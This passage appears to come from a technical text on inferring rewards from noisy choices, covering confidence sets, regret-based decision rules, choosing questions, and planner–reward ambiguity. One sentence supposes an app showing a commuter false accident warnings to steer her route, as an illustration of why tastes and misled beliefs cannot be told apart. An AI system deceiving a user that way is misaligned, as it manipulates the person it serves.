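The residual of a correct θ therefore contains only estimation error. The limit on the length of θ controls the first term. The second depends on how sensitive the log-odds are to errors in the probabilities, which is worst for rare actions. The resulting threshold is

κ = 2ε₁²( M‖Φ₂‖² + mτ²/(p₁ − ε₁)² ) + 2ε₂²( M‖Φ₁‖² + nτ²/(p₂ − ε₂)² )

Here m and n are the players' numbers of actions, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of each player's rarest action, and Φ₁ and Φ₂ contain the feature differences between actions. The confidence set contains the whole identified set if the errors in the estimated probabilities add up to no more than ε₁ for the first player and ε₂ for the second.

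Coverage alone is easy to achieve, since a set containing every possible θ would always cover. Liao and colleagues also prove that their set converges to the identified set in Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. In the example of 1,000 choices, the range 0.43 to 2.28 is 0.28 away from the identified range of 0.5 to 2. With 100,000 choices, the distance falls to 0.03. A single best guess of 1 would stay at a distance of 1 however many choices were observed, because the identified range includes a gap of 2.

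With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance in their theorem is at most a constant times

√( (m² + n² + (m + n) log(1/δ)) / N )

where N is the number of observed plays. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the bound by a factor of ten.

This holds only if the limit M exceeds the squared length of the shortest member of the identified set. In the café example with τ = 1, the identified set is the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, and its shortest member is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared length of 0.5. If the analyst chose M = 0.5, that point would be the whole identified set. An error of only 0.01 in the estimated sum would then let in points 0.1 away, and this distance would shrink in proportion to N^(-1/4) instead of N^(-1/2). Setting M = 1 avoids this slower rate.

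The threshold is also very cautious. The formula can be applied to the 731 choices by treating them as a game against an opponent with only one action. Even if the analyst knew that the rarer option had a probability of 0.269, the formula would give √κ of about 1.9 at 95 per cent confidence. With τ = 1, the gap could then be anything from −0.9 to 2.9, so she couldn't say which option the commuter prefers. She could with the ordinary interval of 0.86 to 1.14, which is entirely above zero.

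In their simulations, Liao and colleagues set κ to 1,000/N instead of using the formula. With six actions per player and τ = 2, the formula would give at least 92,000/N at 95 per cent confidence, even if every action were equally common. A confidence set built with the smaller threshold may still contain the identified set, because the formula is very conservative, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Liao and colleagues measured the error of one θ from each confidence set but did not check how often the set contained the identified set. When the rank condition failed, the chosen θ did not approach the true one, but the choice probabilities it implied did approach the true probabilities.

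For Markov games, Liao and colleagues build such a set for the Q-function at every step. They then subtract the expected value of the next state, using estimated transition probabilities, to get a set of rewards. This version requires the players to visit every state often enough. A variant fits a softmax model to the players' choices across all states and weights each state by how often they visit it. This works even when some states are rarely visited, but the guarantee covers only the average error over states, so the reward in a rare state could still be far off.

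### Guarantees when the temperature is unknown

The confidence set that Virk and colleagues propose contains every pair in which θ has the assumed length C, τ is positive and the residual is at most κ. Proposition 4.8 in their paper states that this set contains the whole identified set with probability at least 1 − δ if the true temperature is at most τ_max and

√κ ≥ ( 2L√(m + n) × C + (√(8(m + n))/ξ) × τ_max ) × ε

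where L limits the length of the feature vectors, ξ is a lower limit on every action's probability, and ε bounds the combined error in the two players' estimated probabilities.

The proof has a gap. It applies the limit τ_max to every pair in the identified set, but the proposition assumes the limit only for the true temperature. Suppose the café visitor's true θ is (1, 0) and her true τ is 1, so τ_max = 1 is a correct limit. The identified set also contains θ = (0.71, 0.71) with τ = 1.41, whose residual is more sensitive to errors in the log-odds. The proof does not guarantee that this pair passes, though it establishes coverage of the true pair and of every other pair with τ up to τ_max.

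An analyst can close the gap by discarding pairs with τ above τ_max, if she is sure of that limit, or by choosing a limit that holds for the whole identified set. Since Xθ = τy and θ has length C, no τ in the set can exceed C‖X‖/‖y‖, where ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which X can stretch a vector. For the two cafés, this limit is 1.41. The limit becomes too large to be useful when choices are nearly uniform, because y is then close to zero.

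Unlike Liao and colleagues, Virk and colleagues prove only coverage, and their condition on κ allows any threshold that is large enough. The confidence set also converges to the identified set if κ shrinks to zero, coverage continues to hold, and choices are not uniform. Under these conditions, the fixed length of θ keeps the surviving pairs in a bounded region, and any limit of these pairs must satisfy the exact equations. This argument does not give a rate of convergence.

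Their threshold can also be too loose to be informative. Consider their simulated games with ten actions per player, a θ of length 1 and a true τ of 2. Suppose the analyst has 10,000 plays and chooses the most favourable settings possible, with ξ at 0.1 and τ_max at 2. At 95 per cent confidence, √κ must be at least 23. Reversing the sign of every weight in θ typically produces a √R of only about 4, so the confidence set would still contain the opposite of the true reward. Excluding that reversed reward would take several hundred thousand plays. Virk and colleagues test their point estimates of θ and τ experimentally, but they do not construct the confidence set or measure its coverage.

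### Taking the threshold from the data

Both formulas depend on quantities the analyst doesn't know, especially the probability of the rarest action. She can put in estimates, but then the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

*Estimation and Confidence Regions for Parameter Sets in Econometric Models* (Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer, 2007) chooses the threshold by resampling. The procedure estimates the identified set, draws many smaller samples from the data, and for each one records the largest suitably scaled residual over the estimated set. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these values. In large samples, the resulting confidence set contains the whole identified set with probability of about 95%.

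A different approach is to measure each residual against its own sampling error. Liu and Lin do this for dynamic games with a method that Anderson and Rubin introduced in 1949. Write e(θ) for the vector of residuals and V(θ) for its estimated variance. They keep every θ for which

e(θ)ᵀ V(θ)⁻¹ e(θ) ≤ c

where c is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each independent equation. For the commuter's 1,000 choices, this is the ordinary interval, because c = 3.84 and its square root is 1.96.

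In a game, V(θ) must include the error in X̂, which matters more for larger θ. Liu and Lin estimate V(θ) by resampling whole markets and repeating every step of the estimation.

They also measured coverage, in simulated games where a firm decides whether to enter a market. The nominal level was 95 per cent:

| Simulated game | 500 markets | 2,000 markets | 8,000 markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival, whose strategy varies a lot | 85.0% | 96.7% | 95.0% |
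| One rival, whose strategy varies little | 93.3% | 91.7% | 97.5% |
| Two rivals, whose strategies vary little | 73.3% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

Each figure comes from only 40 to 80 simulated samples and could be off by several percentage points or more, but the pattern in the last row is clear. A theorem about large samples was a poor guide to the results with 500 markets, where the method combined 75 equations based on noisy estimates of the choice probabilities. Ordinary confidence intervals, which treat X̂ as exact, did not reliably improve with more data. Even with 8,000 markets, they covered the true values of the payoffs that depended on the two rivals in only 75.0 and 77.5 per cent of samples.

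### Rare actions and nearly redundant features

If the commuter chose A 732 times instead of 731, the log-odds would rise by 0.005. But if she takes a certain detour on only 2 of 1,000 mornings, the log-odds of the detour are −6.2. One detour fewer would make them −6.9, and none at all would make them minus infinity. This sensitivity is why the thresholds grow so quickly when actions are rare. In Virk and colleagues' formula, the part of κ that comes from the log-odds is 100 times as large when the smallest probability is 1 per cent as when it is 10 per cent. Their proof also requires a minimum sample. With ten actions per player and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 8,500 plays if the rarest action has a probability of 10 per cent, and about 850,000 if the probability is 1 per cent.

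Dropping rare actions would discard evidence, since the commuter probably dislikes an option she almost never takes. The analyst can keep this evidence by working with the likelihood instead of the log-odds. If the commuter takes the detour on none of 1,000 mornings, its probability is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The log-odds are then below about −5.8, which gives a one-sided limit on the ratio of the value gap to τ.

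A different problem is that nearly redundant features can make individual weights hard to estimate. Suppose τ = 1 and the commuter compares the plain café with two others on separate occasions. Both have gardens, but one has excellent coffee, with features (1, 1), and the other has slightly worse coffee, with features (1, 0.9). The rank condition holds, so unlimited data would determine both weights. But the weight on coffee is ten times the difference between the two log-odds, so the sampling error in that difference is also multiplied by ten. If both true weights are 0.5, 1,000 visits for each comparison would give a 95 per cent interval for the coffee weight of about −1.5 to 2.5, although the sum of the weights would be accurate to within 0.14.

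Liao and colleagues' convergence proof contains the same multiplier, the inverse of the smallest non-zero singular value of X. It measures how weakly the choices respond to θ in the direction where they respond least. Their convergence rate is correct but can be uninformative, because its constant becomes very large as the rank condition gets close to failing.

Liu and Lin's set keeps its coverage in large samples however close this failure is, but it becomes wider. In one series of simulations with 2,000 markets, they reduced the variation in a rival's strategy from 0.4 to 0.02. Along one direction in which payoffs depended on the rival, the set widened from 0.3 to 8.8, while its coverage stayed between 88.8 and 95.0 per cent. If the choices provide no information about some combination of weights, its interval can rightly extend without limit.

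### Empty sets and misleadingly small ones

A confidence set can be empty. Suppose the commuter picks café A over B, B over C, and C over A, each in 731 of 1,000 choices. With τ = 1, each value gap should be about 1, but the three gaps around a cycle must add up to 0. The closest fit sets them all to 0, and its test statistic is 590, far above the 5 per cent threshold of 7.8, so every reward is rejected. Changing the temperature would not help, because no reward can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

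An empty set is evidence that the model is wrong, but it doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The commuter's tastes might have changed between the comparisons, or the record might mix choices by three people. Liu and Lin make this point about markets of several unobserved types. They also note that the test has no power when there are only as many independent equations as unknowns, because some θ then fits perfectly whether or not the model is right.

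A model that fits badly, but not quite badly enough to be rejected, can produce a set that looks precise. Suppose each café in the cycle wins by a smaller margin:

| Wins in each comparison (out of 1,000) | 95 per cent set for each value gap |
|---|---|
| 500 | −0.14 to 0.14 |
| 525 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| 526 | Empty |

The choices in the second row are less consistent with the model than those in the first, yet the range is only a fifth as wide. The range is narrow because even the best-fitting value leaves a residual close to the allowed limit, so only values near it stay within that limit. The analyst should therefore report the smallest residual alongside the set, so that readers can tell whether a narrow range reflects a precise estimate or a poor fit.

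### Questions that need only an ordinary interval

When a question has the same answer for every reward that fits, the analyst can use an ordinary confidence interval. In the earlier example with a 28-minute motorway and two 30-minute streets, the difference in log choice probabilities gave the motorway's advantage in units of noise. If the commuter took the motorway on 427 of 1,000 mornings and River Street on 286, the estimated advantage would be 0.40, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.25 to 0.55.

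Van der Laan and colleagues develop such intervals for sequences with many states, where an analyst would estimate the choice and transition probabilities with machine learning. The software smooths these estimates to reduce noise, which often biases them. The method adds a correction that removes most of this bias's effect on the final answer. Its theory also assumes that no action's probability comes too close to zero, so rare actions remain a problem.

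The analyst still needs τ to express the motorway's advantage in minutes. If the commuter's τ is 5 minutes, the interval is 1.2 to 2.8 minutes. If the analyst knows only that τ is between 2 and 10 minutes, the interval widens to between 0.5 and 5.5 minutes.

### Covering the whole set or the true value

The opening example gave a range of 0.43 to 2.28 for the value gap, built to contain the whole identified set, 0.5 to 2, in 95 per cent of samples. The analyst may instead want a range that contains the commuter's one true gap in 95 per cent of samples.

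A range that has to contain only the true gap, not the whole identified set, can be slightly narrower. Suppose her true gap is 2, the largest value in the set. The range misses it only when the upper end is too low, which happens in 2.5 per cent of samples, because the lower end is too far away to matter. If the true gap is 1, both ends are far away and the range almost never misses it. The analyst can therefore replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors with 1.645, which gives a range of 0.44 to 2.23. This range contains any particular gap in the identified set at least 95 per cent of the time, but contains the whole set only 90 per cent of the time.

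Guido Imbens and Charles Manski made this distinction in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (2004). They also noticed that 1.645 is too small when the identified set is very narrow. If τ were known to be exactly 1, the range could miss the true gap on either side, and it would cover only 90 per cent of the time. Their multiplier c solves

F(c + w/s) − F(−c) = 0.95

where F is the cumulative normal distribution, w is the estimated width of the identified set and s is the larger standard error of its two ends. When w is much larger than s, as in this example, c is 1.645. As w shrinks to 0, c rises to 1.96.

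A confidence set that covers the true value is enough for a claim about one person. Covering the whole set of rewards that fit the choices is better for a claim about all of them, such as "no gap consistent with the choices is above 2.3". It is also better for a group of commuters who have the same ratio but temperatures spread between 0.5 and 2, because every gap from 0.5 to 2 then belongs to one of them. Liao and colleagues aim to cover the whole set, as do Virk and colleagues, while Liu and Lin aim to cover the true value.

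The choice between the two kinds of coverage matters less for pairs of θ and τ than for the gap alone. If X is known and the analyst divides the residual by τ, every pair in the identified set has the same scaled residual. Either all of them pass the threshold or none do, so the two coverage probabilities are equal. They differ only when she reduces the set to a range for a single number, such as the gap.

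### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analyst can get a narrower range from the same 1,000 choices. Suppose that before seeing them she considers every τ between 0.5 and 2 equally likely, whatever the ratio of the gap to τ. Her 95 per cent interval for the gap then runs from about 0.53 to 2.03, compared with 0.44 to 2.23 for the shorter of the two confidence intervals.

With unlimited choices, her interval would run from 0.54 to 1.96. It would lie inside the identified set and exclude some values that fit the choices perfectly. She would learn from the data that the ratio is 1, and the rest of her conclusion about the gap would come from her prior on τ, as in the earlier analysis of the likelihood ridge. She would be 67 per cent sure that the gap is above 1. A colleague who put equal weight on equal percentage changes in τ would be only 50 per cent sure, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.93, and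 more choices of this kind could not reduce their disagreement.

Neither analyst has made an error. If many commuters had true temperatures spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, the first analyst's intervals would contain the true gap for 95 per cent of them. But for a commuter whose τ is 1.98, the first analyst's interval would miss the true gap in virtually every large sample. The second analyst's confidence intervals contain the true gap at least 95 per cent of the time for every τ in the range.

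In *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2012), Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide show that this difference is general. In large samples, the Bayesian set of most probable values leaves out part of the estimated identified set, while a confidence set extends beyond it. They recommend that a Bayesian analyst also report the estimated identified set and her prior over the values in it. Here she would report the range 0.5 to 2 and her assumption that every τ in that range was equally likely.

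## Choosing actions and questions when many rewards remain possible

A set of possible rewards does not by itself determine which action to take. Suppose an app has to book a café for the commuter, given only that her weights on a garden and on good coffee are (cos φ, sin φ), with φ between 0° and 90°. This is the arc that remained in the earlier example when θ had length 1 and τ was at least 1. Sampling error would make the ends of the arc uncertain, but the problem exists even without it.

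Three cafés have a free table. The garden café has features (1, 0), the coffee café has (0, 1), and a compromise café with a small garden and passable coffee has (0.45, 0.45).

### Three rules for three cafés

The maximin rule picks the option whose worst reward, over all the candidate rewards, is highest. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the reward of the best available option minus the reward of the chosen one, both under the same candidate. The average rule puts a prior over the candidates and picks the option with the highest average reward.

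| Café | Worst reward | Worst regret | Average reward (φ uniform) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Coffee | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Compromise | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The garden café is worth cos φ, which falls to 0 if she cares only about coffee. The compromise is worth 0.45(cos φ + sin φ), which never falls below 0.45. Both worst-case rules therefore choose the compromise, while the average rule chooses either of the others.

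Changing the prior would not make the compromise café the best choice on average. If the average weights are a and b, it is worth 0.45(a + b), which is at most 0.9 times the larger weight. It also isn't the best café for any single φ. It comes closest at 45°, where it is worth 0.64 and the others are worth 0.71. The only reason to book it is to guard against a bad outcome.

The app can also hedge by tossing a coin between the garden café and the coffee café. On average this gives 0.5(cos φ + sin φ), which beats the compromise for every φ, and its worst regret is 0.5. For a daily booking, alternating between the two cafés would give the same average. For a single important lunch, though, the coin may send a garden lover to a café with no garden, so the app may reasonably choose the compromise.

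### The unit of reward returns

Worst-case regret and average reward both compare losses under different candidate rewards, so the candidates need a common unit, just as the rewards of two people, A and B, needed one before we could add them. Here we set that unit by assuming that every θ has length 1.

Suppose the analyst instead fixes the difference in reward between the worst and best cafés in the city at 1. Gardens there score from 0 to 1 and coffee from 0 to 2, so she rescales every candidate until θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 1. Someone who cares only about gardens still has weights (1, 0), but someone who cares only about coffee now has (0, 0.5).

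| Café | Worst regret, length 1 | Worst regret, fixed range | Average, length 1 | Average, fixed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Coffee | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Compromise | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

Minimax regret now picks the garden café instead of the compromise, and the average rule no longer has a tie. If the analyst rescales τ along with each θ, every candidate still predicts the same choices as before, so the data can't determine which table to use.

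Doubling every candidate reward would change no decision, but if each could be scaled up separately without limit, the worst regret would be infinite for all three cafés. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that the analyst has to restrict an unbounded set of rewards to a bounded one before applying a worst-case rule, and that it is unclear what bias a particular restriction introduces. Known payments offer a better solution. If every candidate is in euros, and a euro is worth the same to her under each, a regret of €2 is the same loss whichever candidate is true.

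### What counts against each rule

Maximin also depends on the zero point of each candidate reward. Suppose option A is worth 3 and option B 0 under one candidate, and A is worth 1 and B 2 under another. A has the higher worst reward, 1 against 0. Adding 5 to both options under the first candidate changes none of the choices it predicts, but B now has the higher worst reward, 2 against 1. Such constants can't be inferred from choices, and reward shaping can add them freely. Maximin is therefore hard to defend for inferred rewards unless there is a real minimum to protect, such as a budget that must not run out.

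These constants don't affect regret because they cancel. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer regret for a related reason. It penalizes a policy under a given reward only if another policy does better under that same reward, whereas maximin can base its choice entirely on the one candidate reward under which all the options are bad.

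But minimax regret can depend on options that it would never choose. Suppose we add a fourth café with a very large garden and very bad coffee, (2, −2), and return to weights of length 1. If the commuter cares only about gardens, the compromise now has a regret of 1.55, while the garden café's worst regret is still 1. The rule therefore switches from the compromise to the garden café, even though it would not choose the new café, whose worst regret is 3. The rule is also sensitive to the edges of the set, so a slightly more cautious confidence threshold can change the decision.

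The average rule is steadier on both counts, but it needs a prior, and more data of the same kind will not correct that prior. A prior based on what other commuters turned out to like would be much easier to defend than a uniform prior over φ, which is only a convention. With such a prior, the average rule seems the best of the three for small, repeated decisions. If no such prior is available but the rewards are in a common unit, minimax regret at least guarantees that no policy can beat the chosen one by more than the stated amount, whichever candidate is true.

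### Finding the policy with the least regret

A long sequence of choices has too many possible policies to list in a table, so Regan and Boutilier treat the calculation as a game between a planner and an adversary. The planner finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over a short list of candidate rewards. The adversary then searches the whole set of possible rewards for the one under which that policy's regret is largest, and adds it to the list. They repeat these steps until the adversary can't find a reward that gives the policy more regret than those already on the list.

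The adversary's search is the slowest step because the adversary must pick one reward for the whole sequence, so the planner can't work backwards one step at a time as in the Bellman equation. Exact search was practical only for small problems, but an approximate search kept the average error in minimax regret well under 10 per cent. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, speed up the computation by using policies that are optimal for at least one candidate reward. A small subset of these policies was enough for very tight approximations.

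### Replacing the set with one reward

Most software needs a single reward, and most methods return whichever fitting reward the optimiser reaches. If that were (1, 0), the app would book the garden café and risk a regret of 1 without warning.

The average rule is more principled. A policy's total is linear in the reward, so the policy with the lowest average regret is optimal for the average reward. In the café example, the average reward is (0.64, 0.64). Lazzati and Metelli call the average over a bounded set its centroid and derive formulas for it. They first show that a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely than others before any data arrive. They instead bound the soft values and the gaps between Q and the soft value, which gives equal weight to every policy whose action probabilities all exceed a chosen minimum. For an agent who follows the soft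 Bellman equation, the centroid is then log π(a|s), up to scale and a constant.

This is the general formula of Cao and colleagues with the unknown function v set to 0, so the centroid gives the right optimal policy in the original environment, as does every reward that fits. Lazzati and Metelli also bound the data needed to estimate the centroid. The amount grows with 1/ε² for an error of ε and is inversely proportional to the minimum action probability that the analyst assumes.

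Planning with the centroid is riskier in a new environment. On the commuter's original map, with τ = 5, the formula gives each street a reward of −3.5 minutes instead of −20. Suppose roadworks again divert motorway drivers to the junction on half of all mornings, but the city also makes the motorway five minutes faster. On average, the motorway is now five minutes worse than the old road under her true reward but 3.3 minutes better under the centroid, so an app that planned with the centroid would send her on the worse route. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, on a grid where the arrow controls worked in reverse, the policies tended to repeat the expert's actions even though those actions now moved them in the opposite direction. The simulations illustrate this tendency but don't measure how much it reduces reward.

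Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the answer whose largest possible error is smallest. For a single number, this is the midpoint of its possible range. In their demonstration, the algorithm estimates how much a simulated person, Alice, prefers always steering right to always steering left. Six pieces of feedback left a range of −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas a prediction from an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could be wrong by 1.64. The true value was 0.39. The range included both positive and negative values, so the feedback had not established which policy Alice preferred.

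For any symmetric distance that obeys the triangle inequality, using the centre can at best halve the worst error compared with choosing one of the candidates. Regret is not such a distance, so the gain can be larger. The centre can also lie outside the set of candidates. For example, if two candidates assign three actions the values (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5), a reward that ranks the third action first has a worst regret of 0.5, against 1 for either candidate. No mixture of the two candidates ranks the third action alone at the top. Such a reward is useful for planning, but it would be misleading as a description of the person.

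Liao and colleagues suggest using the shortest θ that fits, to avoid large and unstable coefficients. It is unique and easy to compute, and they prove that its estimate converges at the usual N^(−1/2) rate if none of the equations is redundant. In the earlier example of two cafés with τ = 1, it was (0.5, 0.5). The shortest θ also has some merit for making decisions, because a limit on length turns the line of fitting rewards into a segment with the shortest θ at its midpoint, which is the average under a uniform prior on that segment.

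However, there is no special reason to think the shortest solution is the true reward, because it depends on how the analyst scales the features. If the analyst scores the same good coffee as 2 instead of 1, the shortest solution becomes (0.2, 0.4). Coffee then accounts for 80 per cent of the better café's advantage instead of half, although nothing about the commuter has changed.

### Choosing the next question

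The app could also ask her something before it books. Consider two questions, with φ uniform, weights of length 1 and truthful answers:

- Do you prefer the garden café or the coffee café?
- Does one of the two features matter to you more than 2.4 times as much as the other?

Either answer to either question rules out half of the arc, so each question provides one bit of information. After the question about cafés, the app books the one she names, and the average reward rises from 0.64 to 0.90. Her answer about the features doesn't reveal which feature matters more, so the garden and coffee cafés stay tied and the average reward stays at 0.64.

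The value of a question is the expected reward of acting after the answer, minus the expected reward of acting now. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this one-step calculation to assistants that can ask their users, and subtracts a penalty for asking. Lazzati and Metelli give the corresponding worst-case rule, which selects the question with the largest guaranteed reduction in worst-case error. Asking about the cafés cuts the worst regret from 0.55 to 0 whatever she answers. Asking about the features guarantees no reduction, because a "yes" leaves it at 0.55.

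*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that choosing questions by information gain alone can capture an arbitrarily small share of the available benefit. Suppose the app assigns a 50 per cent chance to the commuter wanting to sit indoors, where a mistake costs her €0.10, and a 10 per cent chance to her being unable to drink milk, where a mistake costs €10. Asking about the seat yields more information than asking about milk (1 bit compared with 0.47 bits), but it saves her only €0.05 on average, while asking about milk saves €1.

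Regan and Boutilier tested the same distinction on 20 random decision problems with 50 unknown rewards each. Each question was whether one reward was above the midpoint of its remaining range. One strategy was to ask about the reward with the widest range. The other, decision-focused strategy multiplied each range by how often the current policy, or the adversary's, would collect that reward. It reached zero regret after fewer than 100 questions on average, with 67.8 per cent of the original uncertainty remaining. The widest-range strategy left only 15.6 per cent of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, the decision-focused strategy brought regret almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 per cent of the rewards.

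These results depend on users never answering wrongly. If the commuter answers the question about cafés as noisily as her earlier choices imply, the question's average benefit falls from 0.26 to about 0.08. Her answer also can't rule out any candidate with certainty, so the worst regret over the original arc stays at 0.55. The app would have to repeat the question and build a confidence set from the answers. It would also need a good estimate of β, because an overestimate would make it treat a single wrong answer as nearly conclusive.

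Questions that only shrink the set are worth asking when the reward itself is the goal. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the examples of research on animal behaviour and human preferences, where an analyst may want precise rewards even for states that a trained apprentice already avoids. Such questions are also worth asking when nobody yet knows which decision the reward will serve. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) proves a similar result for agents learning how their environment works. Seeking information for its own sake does not help when the goal is fixed, but it does when someone chooses the goal after seeing the data.

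## Checking whether the noise model is right

Every step so far assumes that the commuter's mistakes follow the softmax rule. Suppose instead that she avoids the motorway because she wrongly believes that accidents often block it. An analyst who assumes softmax choice will conclude that she dislikes the motorway, and an app that optimises the fitted reward will keep her off a road that suits her. Data from more mornings will make the analyst more confident in this wrong conclusion.

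### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The softmax rule with τ = 5 is one planner. Others might include false beliefs, forgetfulness or impatience. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), but the paper assumes the observer knows it perfectly, so there is no sampling error.

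Every reward is compatible with every policy if we don't restrict the planner that maps rewards to policies. This is because for any policy π, there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. So without restricting the planner, we can't learn anything about what the person wants, even from a complete record of their behaviour.

An app that has to act with this little knowledge can't guarantee low regret. Drawing on earlier work about corrupted reward signals, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the app follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose each of two roads could have any reward from −1 to 1. The largest possible regret is 2, when the app picks a road worth −1 over a road worth 1. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected regret to 1, and no rule does better.

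The choice of planner also matters when the app can influence the commuter. Suppose it shows her false accident warnings and she leaves the motorway. One analyst might say that her tastes have changed, and another that her tastes are the same but the warnings misled her, and both accounts would fit everything she does.

### Why simplicity does not select the true pair

Scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, which is its Kolmogorov complexity. Three absurd pairs do very well on this measure:

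| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows π | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, at every step |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always does it |

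A short program can build each of the three absurd pairs from π. Another can recover π from any pair that fits it, by applying the planner to the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than π, and the three absurd pairs are all close to the minimum complexity. This depends on the programming language, since a language with a one-letter word for the true pair would favour that pair. The proof requires a language in which the basic steps of these constructions are short.

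Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of a person's habits are errors and how large those errors are. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of their case. A person's real planner and reward produced her behaviour, so describing them might be one of the shortest ways to describe that behaviour. Even then, the true pair would be only a few lines of code shorter than the absurd ones, and a different programming language could change the result.

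Negating both the planner and the reward gives another rival to the true pair, and this one doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats a reward R as p would treat −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. Under the rival pair, the person's reward is −R, and she is as bad at getting it as she is good at getting R under the true pair. The two pairs differ by two minus signs, so simplicity can hardly distinguish them.

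In the softmax model, this reversed pair is the scale ambiguity with k = −1. If the commuter's dislike of a minute is 1 and her τ is 5, then a dislike of −1 with a τ of −5 gives the same log-odds for every choice. Under the second pair of values, she enjoys every minute on the road and usually takes the route she likes least. The earlier proof for sequences also works with k = −1, because the k's in the soft Bellman equation still cancel.

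A positive k is the milder case because it preserves the ranking of options, while k = −1 reverses it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore regard positive rescaling as unproblematic. They are right when the reward is used to choose a policy, but the scale matters when a fine or another person's reward is added to it. The softmax model excludes negative k by assuming that τ is positive, and no record of choices can confirm that assumption. Observing the commuter in a second environment can resolve the ambiguity from reward shaping, but not this one, because reversing the signs of both the reward and τ leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged there too.

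### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People routinely judge what others want, and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Even with only the modest assumption that the commuter would rather arrive sooner than later, other things being equal, the analyst can reject the reversed pair. But she still can't tell whether the commuter dislikes the motorway or has a false belief about accidents.

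Knowledge of human psychology can further narrow the range of possible planners. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* cites work in which modelling people's systematic errors gave better reward estimates than assuming perfect rationality. This agrees with one of the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues. However, psychologists can only describe how people choose. Someone still has to decide whether a pattern in those choices is an error or a preference, and people disagree about that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment on risky choices in which participants disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

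Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can distinguish pairs that behaviour alone can't. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and must call or fold. She may want to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. She calls. If she estimated her chances from the cards and calls when she expects to win, she wants the money, but if she judged Bob's strength from his manner and calls when she expects to lose, she wants him to win. An observer who could read her algorithm would know which reward she has, provided that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represented it. For a human brain, neuroscientists would have to work out what each pattern of activity represents.

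Another approach learns the link between behaviour and reward from examples, without requiring a specified planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it can predict a reward from new behaviour. The method scored close to the maximum on an existing test with suboptimal behaviour. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however poor they were.

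The method assumes that people behave the same way in the training examples as they do later, an assumption that is also the weak point of calibration tasks. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compared how consistently people chose in experiments with how consistently they shopped in supermarkets, and found no correlation. Even between experimental tasks, the correlations were only moderate. A noise level measured in the laboratory may therefore be unreliable for interpreting people's choices in ordinary life.

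### Which errors leave the inferred reward sound

Skalse and Abate study a narrower problem. An analyst fits a particular model of choice, but the agent follows a different one. They ask when the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly, and when it at least gives the right best policy. The table shows their results for the model that applies softmax to ordinary optimal Q-values, assuming unlimited data:

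| How the agent differs from the assumed model | Right ranking of all policies? | Right best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Different temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Noise of another shape, but the best actions are still the most frequent | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| The best actions are not always the most frequent | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Different discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
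| Different transition probabilities | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A wrong temperature rescales the reward without changing how it ranks policies. If the agent's temperature is τ₀ and the analyst assumes τ₁, the factor is τ₁/τ₀. Skalse and Abate also prove that a wrong temperature is the only modelling error that always preserves the full ranking. The same is true of the soft Bellman model, but under a model of error-free choice, no modelling error always preserves the ranking.

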